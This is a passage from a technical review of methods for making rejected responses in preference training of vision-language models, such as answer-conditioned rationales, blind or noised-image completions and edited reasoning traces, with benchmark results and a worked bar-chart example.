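| Before training | 0.446 | 3.36 |
| Round 1, score pairs | 0.714 | 3.16 |
| Round 2, score pairs | 0.729 | 2.94 |
| Round 2, replaced-score pairs | 0.689 | 3.41 |
| Round 2, merged | 0.727 | 3.43 |
| Round 4, merged | 0.739 | 3.57 |

Training on the score pairs improved the model's scoring, but over the first two rounds its explanations became less consistent with its scores, possibly because each rejected explanation fits its own wrong score. For example, "The subject is dull" is a sensible explanation for a score of 2, but DPO makes it less probable after that score. The replaced-score pairs raised consistency again but made scoring somewhat worse. The merged model kept most of the gains in both scoring and consistency.

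The researchers repeated this with four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on both datasets. After four rounds, scoring had improved in all eight cases and consistency in seven. The exception was the smallest model on AADB. At the start, that model gave every photograph a 9 and praised it.

Training on the replaced-score pairs alone can also make a model much worse. In round 2, the consistency of the LLaVA-1.5-7B copy trained on them fell from 3.15 after round 1 to 1.51 on AVA, and from 3.05 to 0.94 on AADB. GPT-4o's rating of its general writing quality dropped to about 1 out of 4. Merging it with the other copy raised consistency above 3.3 on both datasets.

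Tanji and Yamasaki also compared the full method with simpler training of LLaVA-NeXT-7B on AVA:

| Training | Rank correlation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the true score only | 0.768 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning on the true score and its explanation | 0.702 | 3.13 |
| DPO, all pairs written by the original model | 0.733 | 2.98 |
| DPO, new pairs in each round | 0.739 | 3.57 |

The model trained on scores alone scored best, but it could no longer write a meaningful explanation. DPO scored better than fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, which suggests that the rejected responses helped. However, DPO also involved a second dataset and a merge, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Writing new pairs in each round mattered most for consistency. When all the pairs came from the original model, the explanations ended up less consistent than before training.

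### Consistent explanations can still be wrong

GPT-4o received the score and the explanation but not the photograph, so its rating can't reveal made-up visual details or a wrong score that the explanation defends well. One test photograph of a red rock formation had a true score of 3. After four rounds of training, the model described the view as breathtaking and a perfect example of natural beauty, and GPT-4o gave the explanation its top rating for consistency.

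The replaced-score pairs have the same weakness. After a 7, praise is likely to be the chosen explanation and criticism the rejected one, so a model can often tell them apart by tone without using the image. The loss fell faster on these pairs than on the score pairs, and for AVA the researchers cut the data to 30% of the amount used for scoring. An easy cue such as tone would explain the faster drop, although they didn't test for it. They leave open whether the explanations reflect how the model arrives at its scores.

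In aesthetic judgments, it is also easy to argue for a wrong answer without stating anything false. For a photograph of a freight train with a true score of 7, the original model called the subject "somewhat mundane", while the trained model described the same train as part of "a powerful and dynamic scene". But on the bar chart, a worked solution that ends in 4 has to contain a wrong reading or calculation. Rejected rationales for charts could therefore be more useful for training perception than those for photographs, provided that each contains a specific error.

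*Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization and explainable vision-language reasoning* (2026) also keeps the answer fixed. It uses disaster photographs posted with tweets, and both responses in a pair give the true damage label with a rationale. Human annotators help make the pairs, so the method doesn't rely on a model to argue for a wrong label.

### Explaining a verdict to train a judge

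A rationale about a wrong response can also be true, if it explains what is wrong with that response. In *VL-GenRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) used such rationales to train a judge, a model that assesses another model's response to an image and a question. The judge writes its reasoning, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the response is of high quality. When one response called a zebra a deer, the judge identified the mistake in its rationale and cited the black and white stripes.

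To create the training data, the researchers collected good and bad responses and had a larger model, Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct, write a rationale for each. They tried two prompts. In the first, they gave the model the verdict, "Yes" or "No", and asked for a step-by-step justification. In the second, they withheld the verdict, asked only for crucial and obvious errors, and told the model not to judge whether the response was correct.

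They tested the judges on VLRewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses in which one is better. The overall accuracy, with two subsets for the Qwen judge, was:

| Training data | Qwen-VL-7B, overall | Hallucination subset | Reasoning subset | InternVL-4B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked pairs without rationales | 67.3 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 67.9 |
| With justifications of a supplied verdict | 57.0 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
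| With critiques written without the verdict | 70.9 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 71.4 |

Training on justifications of a supplied verdict made both judges worse overall than training without rationales. They became less accurate at detecting hallucinations, although their accuracy on the reasoning subset rose. Zhang, Miao and colleagues attribute the harm to biases that the judge inherits from flawed responses. It may also matter that the larger model knew the verdict before writing the justification, whereas the judge has to reach its verdict through what it writes. A justification can begin with approval of the response and then list supporting details, and a judge that learns this pattern commits to a verdict before it has checked the image.

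The experiment doesn't prove that knowing the verdict caused the damage, because only the critique prompt limited the rationale to serious errors and asked for clear reasons why they were errors. Running the critique prompt with and without the verdict would separate the two explanations.

### Before the answer or after it

The same problem affects any trace that a model writes before its answer. Let $x$ be the image and question, $c$ the trace and $a$ the answer. If a developer samples responses without supplying an answer and keeps those that end in $a$, the traces follow the distribution

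$$\pi(c \mid x, a) = \frac{\pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c)}{\pi(a \mid x)}$$

Answer checking keeps traces in which the model reached $a$ on its own, so when $a$ is wrong, they contain errors the model really makes. A prompt that reveals the answer changes the input, so the model may write traces it would otherwise rarely produce. For the answer 4, answer checking might return mostly traces that misread the lamb bar, while the prompted model might write mostly unsupported assertions. Training against those assertions does little to correct the misreading.

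Tanji and Yamasaki avoided this difference by putting the score before the explanation. A response then has the probability $\pi(a \mid x)\,\pi(e \mid x, a)$, where $x$ is the input, $a$ is the score and $e$ is the explanation. They inserted a score and sampled the explanation from the second factor, as if the model had chosen that score itself. The prompt contained no hint that could leak into the explanation.

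In this order, the explanation comes too late to help with the answer. The model has already answered when it writes that the lamb bar reaches 7. Training on explanations might still improve answers by changing the shared weights, but in the fine-tuning comparison on AVA, adding explanations lowered the rank correlation from 0.768 to 0.702. Gains in consistency from this kind of training are therefore weak evidence that the same pairs would improve reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

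### Checking what the generator wrote

STaR's failures show what reasoning backwards from an answer can look like. Some rationales contained statements related to the question but no reason for the answer. Others consisted only of assertions that the answer must have some property and that the chosen option had it. STaR kept these rationales because they all ended in the right answer. In experiments where some training examples included the hint, the model also appeared to learn that the hinted answer was always the final one.

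*OpenMedReason* (2026), which builds reasoning data for medical images, uses a verifier model to check for this kind of emptiness. The verifier is prompted to reject a rationale that states the answer without explaining it, or that could support more than one option. The second criterion also applies to the bar chart example. The rationale "The beef bar is clearly taller than the lamb bar. The difference is 4" would fit an answer of 5 just as well. The misread trace gives heights of 10 and 6, so only 4 follows from it.

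Telling the model not to mention the supplied answer removes the most obvious clue, but rationales for wrong answers may still be vaguer, shorter or more hesitant than those for right ones. DPO can then train the model to avoid that style instead of the error. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) compares three ways of writing the responses in a pair, using the same loss for each. Pairs whose style differences weren't controlled gave the lowest accuracy on both medical benchmarks, 56.64% on SLAKE and 57.42% on VQA-RAD. Those pairs aren't specifically answer-conditioned rationales, but the same risk applies whenever the chosen and rejected responses come from different instructions.

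Generators don't always write a rationale for the false answer they are given. LLaVA-Reasoner's filter caught some wrong annotations because of this. One gave "water" as the drink in a cooler, but GPT-4o described bottles that looked like beer and answered "beer". The filter discarded the response because its answer didn't match the annotation, which also removed the bad annotation. If GPT-4o had described water bottles and answered "water", the false trace would have entered the training set as a good example.

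For rejected rationales, a developer would reverse the filter and keep only those that end in the supplied wrong answer. This removes rationales in which the model refuses to give that answer, but not those that describe the image correctly and then add the wrong answer at the end. In Tanji and Yamasaki's data, the explanations only partly matched their inserted scores. If a model praises a good photograph even after an inserted score of 2, replacing the 2 with the true score of 7 produces a rejected response in which the score and the explanation are both right.

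## Negatives made by hiding or damaging the image

A model told to argue for a given wrong answer may write things it would never write on its own. To get wrong traces with a more natural prompt, developers can ask the ordinary question but hide or damage the image. The model usually still writes a fluent response, filling in the missing details with what similar images tend to show.

Researchers call these expectations language priors, because the model learns them mostly from text. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured them with ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three images each. Each question suggests a usual answer. One image agrees with that answer and the other two contradict it, for example by showing a soccer ball shaped like a ring. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, received only the text, it got 92.3% of the usual answers right and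 none of the unusual ones. With the images, it got 66.2% of the unusual ones right, while people got 98.3%.

In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) show the prior gradually taking over. As they added more noise to an encoded photograph of a bear, the word "bear" became less probable, while "person", "man" and "woman" became more probable and eventually overtook it. They attribute this to the models training on far more text than paired images and text, which makes them fall back on patterns learned from text when the visual signal is weak.

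### Finishing a response without the image

Wang and colleagues used this effect to make MMPR's pairs for questions without a checkable answer. Their method, Dropout Next-Token Prediction (DropoutNTP), has four steps:

1. InternVL2-8B answers a question about an image. Its whole response becomes the chosen one.
2. A program removes the second half of the response.
3. The same model receives the question and the first half, but not the image, and finishes the response.
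4. The first half and the new ending together become the rejected response.

With the sound trace about the bar chart, the result might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| First half, shared by both | The beef bar reaches 10. The lamb bar |
| Ending of the chosen trace | reaches 7. 10 − 7 = 3. |
| Ending of the rejected trace | reaches 8. 10 − 8 = 2. |

The text doesn't give the height of the lamb bar, so without the chart 8 is as plausible as 7. The developers hide the chart only while the model writes the rejected ending. During DPO training, the model receives the chart with both responses, so the loss makes "8" less probable for this chart. Both responses have the same first half, so its terms cancel in the loss.

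The DPO gradient shows what such pairs teach on average. Suppose that the first half ends just before the height of the lamb bar. Let $p_v(t)$ be the probability that the model writes token $t$ next when it has the image, and $p_0(t)$ the probability when it doesn't. The chosen token is a sample from $p_v$ and the rejected one a sample from $p_0$. If training could adjust the score of each token directly, the first update would on average change the score of $t$ in proportion to

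$$p_v(t) - p_0(t)$$

Some invented probabilities show the consequences:

| Next number | With the image | Without the image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

Training raises the score of 7 and lowers those of 8 and 5, the typical blind guesses. It also slightly raises the score of the wrong answer 6. DropoutNTP doesn't use the true height, so it strengthens whatever the image makes more probable, including a misreading. These pairs can therefore train a model to rely more on the image without teaching it to read the image correctly. If the model usually read the lamb bar as 6, they would reinforce that error.

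### A test that changed only the rejected responses

Wang and colleagues compared the blind endings with the rejected responses in RLAIF-V, whose developers had a model split responses into claims and check each one. They kept RLAIF-V's prompts and chosen responses and replaced only the rejected ones. They measured the effect on InternVL2-8B with two benchmarks. Object HalBench counts the responses that mention an object missing from the image and measures the share of object mentions that are false. In MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 compares the model's responses with human ones.

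| Training | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | MMHal-Bench, score | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 40.6 |
| RLAIF-V's pairs | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 32.3 |
| Same pairs with blind endings as the rejected responses | 7.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 31.3 |

The two sets of rejected responses worked about equally well, but the blind endings take fewer tokens to generate. In a separate estimate for questions from M3CoT, DropoutNTP used 571.2 tokens per pair and RLAIF-V's method used 992.7.

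However, the chosen responses in this test still came from RLAIF-V. When developers use DropoutNTP by itself, the chosen response is the model's own unchecked output. The test is therefore good evidence that blind endings can replace checked rejected responses, but not that developers can also stop checking the chosen ones. It also measured only hallucination, so it doesn't show how much blind endings help with multi-step reasoning.

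The researchers repeated the test with different cuts:

| Share of the response kept | Object HalBench, responses (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 9.3 | 40.6 |
| First half | 7.6 | 31.3 |
| First three quarters | 11.6 | 36.5 |

According to Wang and colleagues, keeping only a quarter of the original response makes the rejected one so poor that the model learns little from it, while keeping three quarters leaves too small a difference in quality. The bar chart trace fits this explanation. If only "The beef bar" remains, the ending written without the image might give heights of 50 and 30, far from the chart's values. If the cut comes after "The lamb bar reaches 7", only a subtraction is left, which the model can do without the chart.

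### When the blind ending is just as good

DropoutNTP assumes that a response finished without the image is worse than the original. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the originals may contain errors, but expect the blind endings to contain more. That is reasonable on average, but individual pairs can break the assumption in several ways:

- The second half doesn't need the image, as when only the subtraction remains.
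- The first half already contains the answer. If a response opens with "The difference is 3", the blind ending may simply explain how 3 follows.
- The original misreads the image in its second half, and the blind ending happens to be right. The labels are then the wrong way round.

The first two cases probably do limited damage. If the image doesn't affect what comes next, the original and blind endings are samples from the same distribution, so their effects average out over many pairs. Such pairs add noise and waste computing time. The third case trains the model towards an error, and DropoutNTP cannot detect it.

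Wang and colleagues had the model start its response by describing the visual content for charts and documents, and by giving background knowledge for science questions. They report that these openings kept the rejected responses from being much worse than the chosen ones. But a detailed description also gives the model a written substitute for the image. If the first half of a response lists the height of every bar, the ending the model writes without the image is still likely to be correct.

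The blind endings also tend to be shorter. In these pairs, chosen responses average 211.4 tokens and rejected ones 171.2. If every chosen response is cut at its midpoint, the original endings average about 106 tokens and the blind ones about 65. DPO could therefore lower its loss partly by favoring longer endings, whatever they contain.

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces RLAIF-V-Bias, a dataset of preference pairs meant to counter a model's reliance on one kind of input. It trains on these pairs with a variant of DPO whose loss is adjusted during training to be more or less robust to unreliable pairs.

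### Damaging the image instead of removing it

A damaged image still shows roughly what the picture is about, so the model's response can stay on topic while getting details wrong. Pi and colleagues used this in Bootstrapped Preference Optimization (BPO). They took about 168,000 chosen responses from existing datasets of captions, conversations and questions about text in images. They made one set of rejected responses by adding random noise to the encoded image and having LLaVA-1.5 respond, and a second set by having a language model insert errors into the chosen responses.

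They also tested whether the noise itself was useful. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions that combine several skills, the 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

| Rejected responses | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 31.7 |
| Written with the clear image | 32.4 |
| Written with the noisy image | 34.3 |

Using ordinary responses from the model as the rejected ones raised the score by 0.7 points, and using responses to a noisy image raised it by 2.6. Ordinary responses probably helped less because many of them are good, so rejecting them teaches the model little. The full method, which uses both kinds of rejected response, reached 36.8, compared with 33.3 after fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The share of responses with hallucinated objects on Object HalBench fell from 45.9% to 31.9%. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and most of this training data is descriptions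 and answers rather than reasoning traces.

Random noise may not hide the detail that matters. In *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead calculated how each pixel affects the probability of the chosen response, changed the pixels slightly to lower that probability, and repeated this 20 times. The model then answered the question from the altered image, and its answer became the rejected response.

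They trained two newer models on stored pairs of this kind, using a loss adapted from GRPO instead of DPO. They measured hallucination with CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with those in the image. CHAIR_S is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR_I is the percentage of all mentioned objects that are absent.

| Rejected responses | Qwen2-VL-7B, CHAIR_S | Qwen2-VL-7B, MM-Vet | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIR_S | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MM-Vet |
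|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.9 | 57.9 | 14.1 | 62.2 |
| From random noise | 10.2 | 58.5 | 12.4 | 61.5 |
| From targeted noise | 7.8 | 59.8 | 7.5 | 61.3 |

Targeted noise reduced hallucination much more than random noise in both models. On general questions, however, the MM-Vet score rose for one model and fell slightly for the other.

One of their examples suggests why targeted noise works better. When Qwen2-VL was asked which historical landmarks an image showed, it replied that there was a castle under random noise, but named the Colosseum and the Pantheon under targeted noise. The second reply follows the question and makes specific false claims that DPO or a similar loss can train against. Liu and colleagues attribute such claims to the model's language priors. But targeted noise can also add misleading visual evidence, so the model may rarely make some of these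 errors with a normal image.

Their method also avoids some of the pairs that cause trouble for DropoutNTP. For each candidate chosen response $o$, they computed its image information gain:

$$\text{IIG}(o,q,v) = \log p_\theta(o \mid q, v) - \log p_\theta(o \mid q, v_{\text{blank}})$$

Here $v_{\text{blank}}$ is a blank image of the same size. A score of 3 means the real image makes the response about 20 times as probable as the blank one does. A response the model could have written without the image scores near zero. Liu and colleagues drew their 10,000 chosen responses from those with high scores, which depend on the image but don't necessarily describe it correctly.

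### Corrected traces with three kinds of rejected trace

The methods so far come mostly from work on descriptions and general responses. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that write a separate reasoning trace before each answer. When a trace contained a hallucination, the answer usually did too, while answers that followed traces without hallucinations almost never contained one. This is a good reason to try training on better traces, though it doesn't prove that errors in the trace cause errors in the answer, because an easy image would make both more accurate.

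The C3PO method starts with 20,000 images and questions from RLAIF-V, each with a reference answer. The model writes its own reasoning traces, a program removes the 10% of tokens it ranks as least important, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the shortened traces. The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model for preference training.

To make a chosen trace, the researchers give Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct the image, the question, the reference answer and the smaller model's trace. Qwen3-VL corrects statements that don't match the image while changing as little as possible. The program then shortens the corrected trace, and the researchers attach the reference answer. Some other methods also give the model the answer, but have it write a new rationale backwards from the answer instead of editing an existing trace. Fang and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL's corrections were unsatisfactory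 for some samples, so some chosen traces probably still contain errors.

The reference model writes three rejected responses for each chosen one:

| Rejected response | Image | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | Complete | Ordinary question |
| Visually induced | 30% of the image tokens masked at random | Ordinary question |
| Induced by instruction | Complete | Rely on language priors and invent plausible details |

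For the bar chart, the second response might give the wrong height for lamb if the mask covers that bar. If the mask covers only the background, the trace may be entirely correct but is still used as the rejected one. The third response is more likely to contain an error, but like a rationale for a wrong answer, it may not contain the model's usual mistakes.

During training, C3PO compares the traces by themselves as well as the complete responses. Fang and colleagues tested it on five reasoning models, which wrote captions for 300 photographs. The CHAIR_S scores were:

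| Model | Original | After fine-tuning on shortened traces | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

The full method lowered CHAIR_S for all five models, by 1.7 to 5.4 points, but the share of that drop due to preference pairs varied widely. There were 300 captions, so each accounts for a third of a point. Preference training reduced the number of captions with hallucinated objects by 15 for R1-Onevision and 13 for Orsta-R1, but by only two for MM-Eureka and one for MM-R1. CHAIR_I worsened slightly after preference training for MM-R1 and ThinkLite.

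For Orsta-R1, the researchers also removed the two kinds of induced response and kept only the original output as the rejected side. In addition to CHAIR, they had a GPT-4o mini evaluator look for false sentences in detailed descriptions of other photographs:

| Training of Orsta-R1 | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 8.5 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuning on shortened traces only | 39.7 | 7.7 | 29.2 |
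| C3PO without induced responses | 37.0 | 7.9 | 28.4 |
| Full C3PO | 35.3 | 6.9 | 26.3 |

Without the induced responses, CHAIR_S rises from 35.3 to 37.0, a difference of five captions. That alone would be weak evidence, but the other two measures also get worse, so the induced responses probably help, at least for this model.

The experiment removed the masked-image responses and the instructed ones together, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from damaging the image. It also cut the rejected responses per question from three to one, which gave the model fewer comparisons to learn from. A fairer test would keep three rejected responses in every version and change only how the model wrote them.

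### Making the image the rejected element

All these methods damage the image to obtain a different text, then show the model the original image during training. Image DPO, which Luo and colleagues developed, keeps the text the same and makes the damaged image part of the training pair. For the bar chart, the contrast looks like this:

| Method | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DropoutNTP | Clear chart, trace ending in 3 | Clear chart, trace ending in 2 |
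| Image DPO | Clear chart, answer 3 | Blurred chart, answer 3 |

Luo and colleagues argue that in ordinary pairs a model can sometimes tell the good answer from the bad one by the text alone. In Image DPO the text is identical, so only the image can separate the two sides. Let $v_w$ be the original image, $v_l$ the damaged one and $a$ the answer. With log-ratios as in DPO (the formula in the paper's main text omits the logarithms), the loss is

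$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid v_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid v_w,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid v_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid v_l,q)}\right]\right)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ generally no longer cancels in the loss, because the two sides have different images. Luo and colleagues offer a proof that their loss is an upper bound on the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a looser connection than in the original derivation. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also keeps the response fixed and varies only the image.

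To create the data, a vision-language model starts from existing photographs, directs image generators and editors to make new pictures, and writes questions and answers about them. The researchers then blur or pixelate each picture, or edit its content. They compared the result with Text-DPO, which uses the same process to generate pictures and questions but contrasts a good answer with a bad one. They also ran Text-DPO on damaged pictures, to check whether exposure to such pictures was enough. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on ViLP's unusual answers was:

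| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7 |
| Text-DPO | 31.3 |
| Text-DPO with damaged images | 31.0 |
| Image DPO | 34.2 |

Exposure to damaged images evidently doesn't explain the gain. Image DPO also lowered the model's CHAIR_S from 49.1 to 45.0. The largest improvement on ViLP, from 8.7% to 20.8% for Cambrian-8B, could come entirely from better formatting. The benchmark requires one-word answers, and before training, the model broke that rule in 62% of cases. When the researchers reviewed those responses by hand, they judged 59% of them correct in context.

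Image DPO can also penalize a correct answer, as happens when a blind ending turns out to be right. If the blurred chart is still readable, 3 is the correct answer for both images, but the loss makes it less probable for the blurred one. A model could also lower the loss without reading clear charts any better, by learning to recognize blur and giving any answer a lower probability when the image is blurred. Changing the lamb bar from 7 to 5 instead avoids both problems. The edited chart is as sharp as the original, but 3 is now wrong, so the model has to read the height of the bar to tell the two charts apart.

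## Negatives made by editing a good trace

A developer can make a rejected trace by editing the text of one believed to be sound. The developer picks a type of error, inserts it and leaves the rest alone. The original becomes the chosen trace, and the edited copy, called a perturbed negative, becomes the rejected one. The developer knows exactly what changed, just as when redrawing the lamb bar at 5 instead of 7.

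A developer who edits an error into a good trace knows what the error is and where it occurs. Checking the answer can show that a trace went wrong but not where, and a response written without the image may contain no error. Editing requires good traces, so it suits datasets that already contain worked solutions or full-sentence answers.

### Random digits in worked solutions

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, built such pairs for mathematics problems without images. They used the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and compared single steps instead of whole solutions. The prompt holds the question and the true steps so far. The chosen response is the next true step, and the rejected response is a wrong step, which they made in two ways:

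- **Digit corruption.** A program replaces every digit in the true step with a random one and leaves all other characters alone. Steps without digits don't enter the dataset.
- **A weaker model.** A smaller language model reads the same prompt and writes the next step.

In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The first step of the correct solution is "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May." Digit corruption turned this into "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May." A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, asked for the next step, restated the April figure and correctly gave 24 for May. Using its step as the rejected one in DPO would train the model against sound reasoning. Lahlou and colleagues therefore randomized the digits in the weaker models' steps too, and found that results were worse without this randomization.

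They fine-tuned Falcon2-11B, a 2024 model, on the true steps and then ran DPO. AQuA contains algebra questions with five options, and ARC contains school science questions.

| Training of Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the true steps | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| + DPO, true steps with random digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| + DPO, steps from Gemma-2B with random digits | 53.7 | 29.9 | 75.9 |
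| + DPO, steps from Llama-7B with random digits | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |

After DPO with rejected traces made by corrupting the true steps, the model solved 46 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and 11 more of the 254 AQuA questions than after fine-tuning alone. The AQuA result would be weak evidence by itself, but accuracy on AQuA also rose in a repeat of the experiment with training solutions from AQuA, from 31.5% after fine-tuning to 37.4% after DPO.

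The weaker models' steps probably helped less because they differ from the true steps in wording as well as in numbers, so DPO can lower its loss by learning the difference in wording. A corrupted copy differs from the true steps only in its numbers, so DPO has to learn from those.

Randomizing the numbers in an equation usually makes it false. If a program randomizes the four digits in "10 − 7 = 3", only about 1% of the altered versions are correct subtractions, so a model can nearly always find the error by checking the arithmetic, without reading the problem or looking at a chart. Changing "The lamb bar reaches 7" to "The lamb bar reaches 2" introduces no arithmetic error, so a vision-language model would have to read the bar to find the mistake.

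### Rewriting a true answer in the same style

Lahlou and colleagues suggested, as future work, having a language model make slight changes to a true step until it is wrong. *VaPR*, published in October 2025, uses this kind of editing for questions about images. Its 30,000 pairs come from the data used to train LLaVA-1.5, in three stages:

1. **Filter.** The researchers removed multiple-choice questions, questions without images and questions about text in images. They kept yes-or-no questions but turned the answers into full sentences. About 270,000 examples remained.
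2. **Sort.** Keywords in the question assigned each example to one of ten tasks, such as color, counting, spatial reasoning or captioning.
3. **Edit.** GPT-4o received a sample of the questions with their true responses and an instruction specific to the task. It had to make each response wrong but realistic, with as few changes to the wording as possible.

GPT-4o edited the text without the image. This works if the original response is true, because replacing "four planes" with "six planes" then makes it false. If the original response is wrong, the edit could accidentally correct it.

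For colors and counts, the prompt also listed values that GPT-4o had recently overused and had to avoid. Without this list, "six" might appear in a large share of the rejected responses, and DPO could lower the loss by making "six" less probable everywhere.

The better edits carry a change through the whole response. For example, one chosen response counts three bears, an adult and two cubs, while the rejected version counts seven, an adult and six cubs. Both sums are correct, so a model needs the image to tell which response is right. Reviewers checked 500 pairs and judged that 97% met the criteria for a hard negative, a rejected response that closely resembles the chosen one except for the error that matters. A few of the published examples are weaker. In one, the question asks about the weather and the edit changes "pouring rain" to "light drizzle", but both responses still say that it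 is rainy.

Many of the responses are single sentences, not reasoning traces. A typical pair contrasts "The room has hard wood floors" with "The room has carpeted floors". Even some examples labeled as general reasoning, such as an explanation of why a man might photograph a cake, have no chain of steps to break. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about editing long traces.

The researchers ran DPO on six models and, for comparison, fine-tuned each of them on the chosen responses alone. For the three models with 7 billion parameters, the scores in the paper give these averages over ten benchmarks:

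| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 43.8 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 62.9 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 67.3 | 59.0 | 67.9 |

The paper's headline gains of 6.5%, 4.0% and 1.5% for the three model families are relative, so the gains in points are smaller. Half of LLaVA's total improvement comes from one benchmark of open-ended questions, where its score rose from 64.8 to 76.2. On MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, the three models gained 0.7, 0.7 and 1.2 points.

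Fine-tuning on the chosen responses made all six models worse on average. LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on that data, so it had little new to learn from it. This makes *VaPR* unusually good evidence that rejected responses can teach a model something the chosen ones don't. DPO keeps the model close to the reference model, which may explain why it didn't do the same damage as fine-tuning, but staying close can't by itself raise a model above its starting point.

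Training on the pairs also changed how the models answered yes-or-no questions. On NaturalBench, a benchmark built to expose models that don't look closely at the image, all three model families favored "Yes" before training and "No" afterwards. The preference for "No" was clearest in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The paper presents the change as reduced bias, but it could also be a new bias toward "No".

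The method also works when the editor is Qwen3-32B, an open model, instead of GPT-4o. Models trained on 10,000 pairs made with Qwen3-32B reached 99% of the performance of models trained on the same number made with GPT-4o.

### Length and style as shortcuts

This care with wording is meant to keep a model trained with DPO from learning differences in length and style. If many rejected responses both miscounted the planes and described their white trails, the model could lower the loss by avoiding such descriptions, without learning to count planes. Answer-conditioned rationales and blind endings also carry the risk of teaching length and style.

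*VaPR* compares its pairs with four other datasets. The distance below is how many words must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other. The last column gives the average for LLaVA-1.5-7B over the same ten benchmarks, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Preference data | Distance in words | Length difference in tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 3 | 46.0 |
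| POVID | 30 | 16 | 44.8 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 18 | 43.7 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 15 | 43.2 |
| CSR | 97 | 27 | 44.1 |

The model trained on the closest pairs has the best score, but this doesn't prove that closeness is the reason. Short responses have small distances anyway, and the other models are published versions whose developers used different images and training methods. CSR also doesn't fit the pattern, since it has the largest distance but scores higher than two of the other models.

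The researchers also tracked reward accuracy, which is how often the chosen response had the higher log-ratio during training. It quickly reached 100% with POVID, whose rejected responses come from GPT-4V, but rose gradually with VaPR. The researchers take the quick rise as a sign that the model was learning from length and style, though obvious factual errors could produce the same curve.

The two responses in a pair can also be too similar. SIMA builds its pairs from two responses by the model in training, and in about 20% of pairs the responses were identical. Identical responses cancel in the loss, so the model learns nothing from those pairs. Reward accuracy on SIMA stayed near 50%.

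Even in VaPR, the rejected response is longer in 79% of pairs, though by only about one token on average. The medical comparison mentioned earlier is better evidence that style matters, because it used the same loss throughout.

### A small model that imitates the edits

*SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) used edited traces to train models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Before answering, the model writes a series of labeled steps, which the researchers call virtual tools, although no outside program runs. In the VISUAL-VERIFY step, for example, the model checks what the image shows, and in POLICY-GATE it decides whether to help.

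The steps give an editor clear places to insert an error. Xu and colleagues define five types in two categories:

| Category | Type | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | Omission | Leaves out a step needed for a safe or correct answer |
| Tool selection | Inappropriate choice | Uses a step that doesn't suit the task |
| Tool execution | Semantic inconsistency | Puts one kind of analysis under the name of another |
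| Tool execution | Erroneous content | States something false about the image or context |
| Tool execution | Broken chain | Makes consecutive steps contradict each other |

Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the chosen traces and answers. For each of 3,000 good responses, the researchers picked an error type at random and had Gemini insert it. They used these edited responses only to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-3B until it could write faulty traces by itself, then sampled from it to get the rejected responses for 18,654 pairs.

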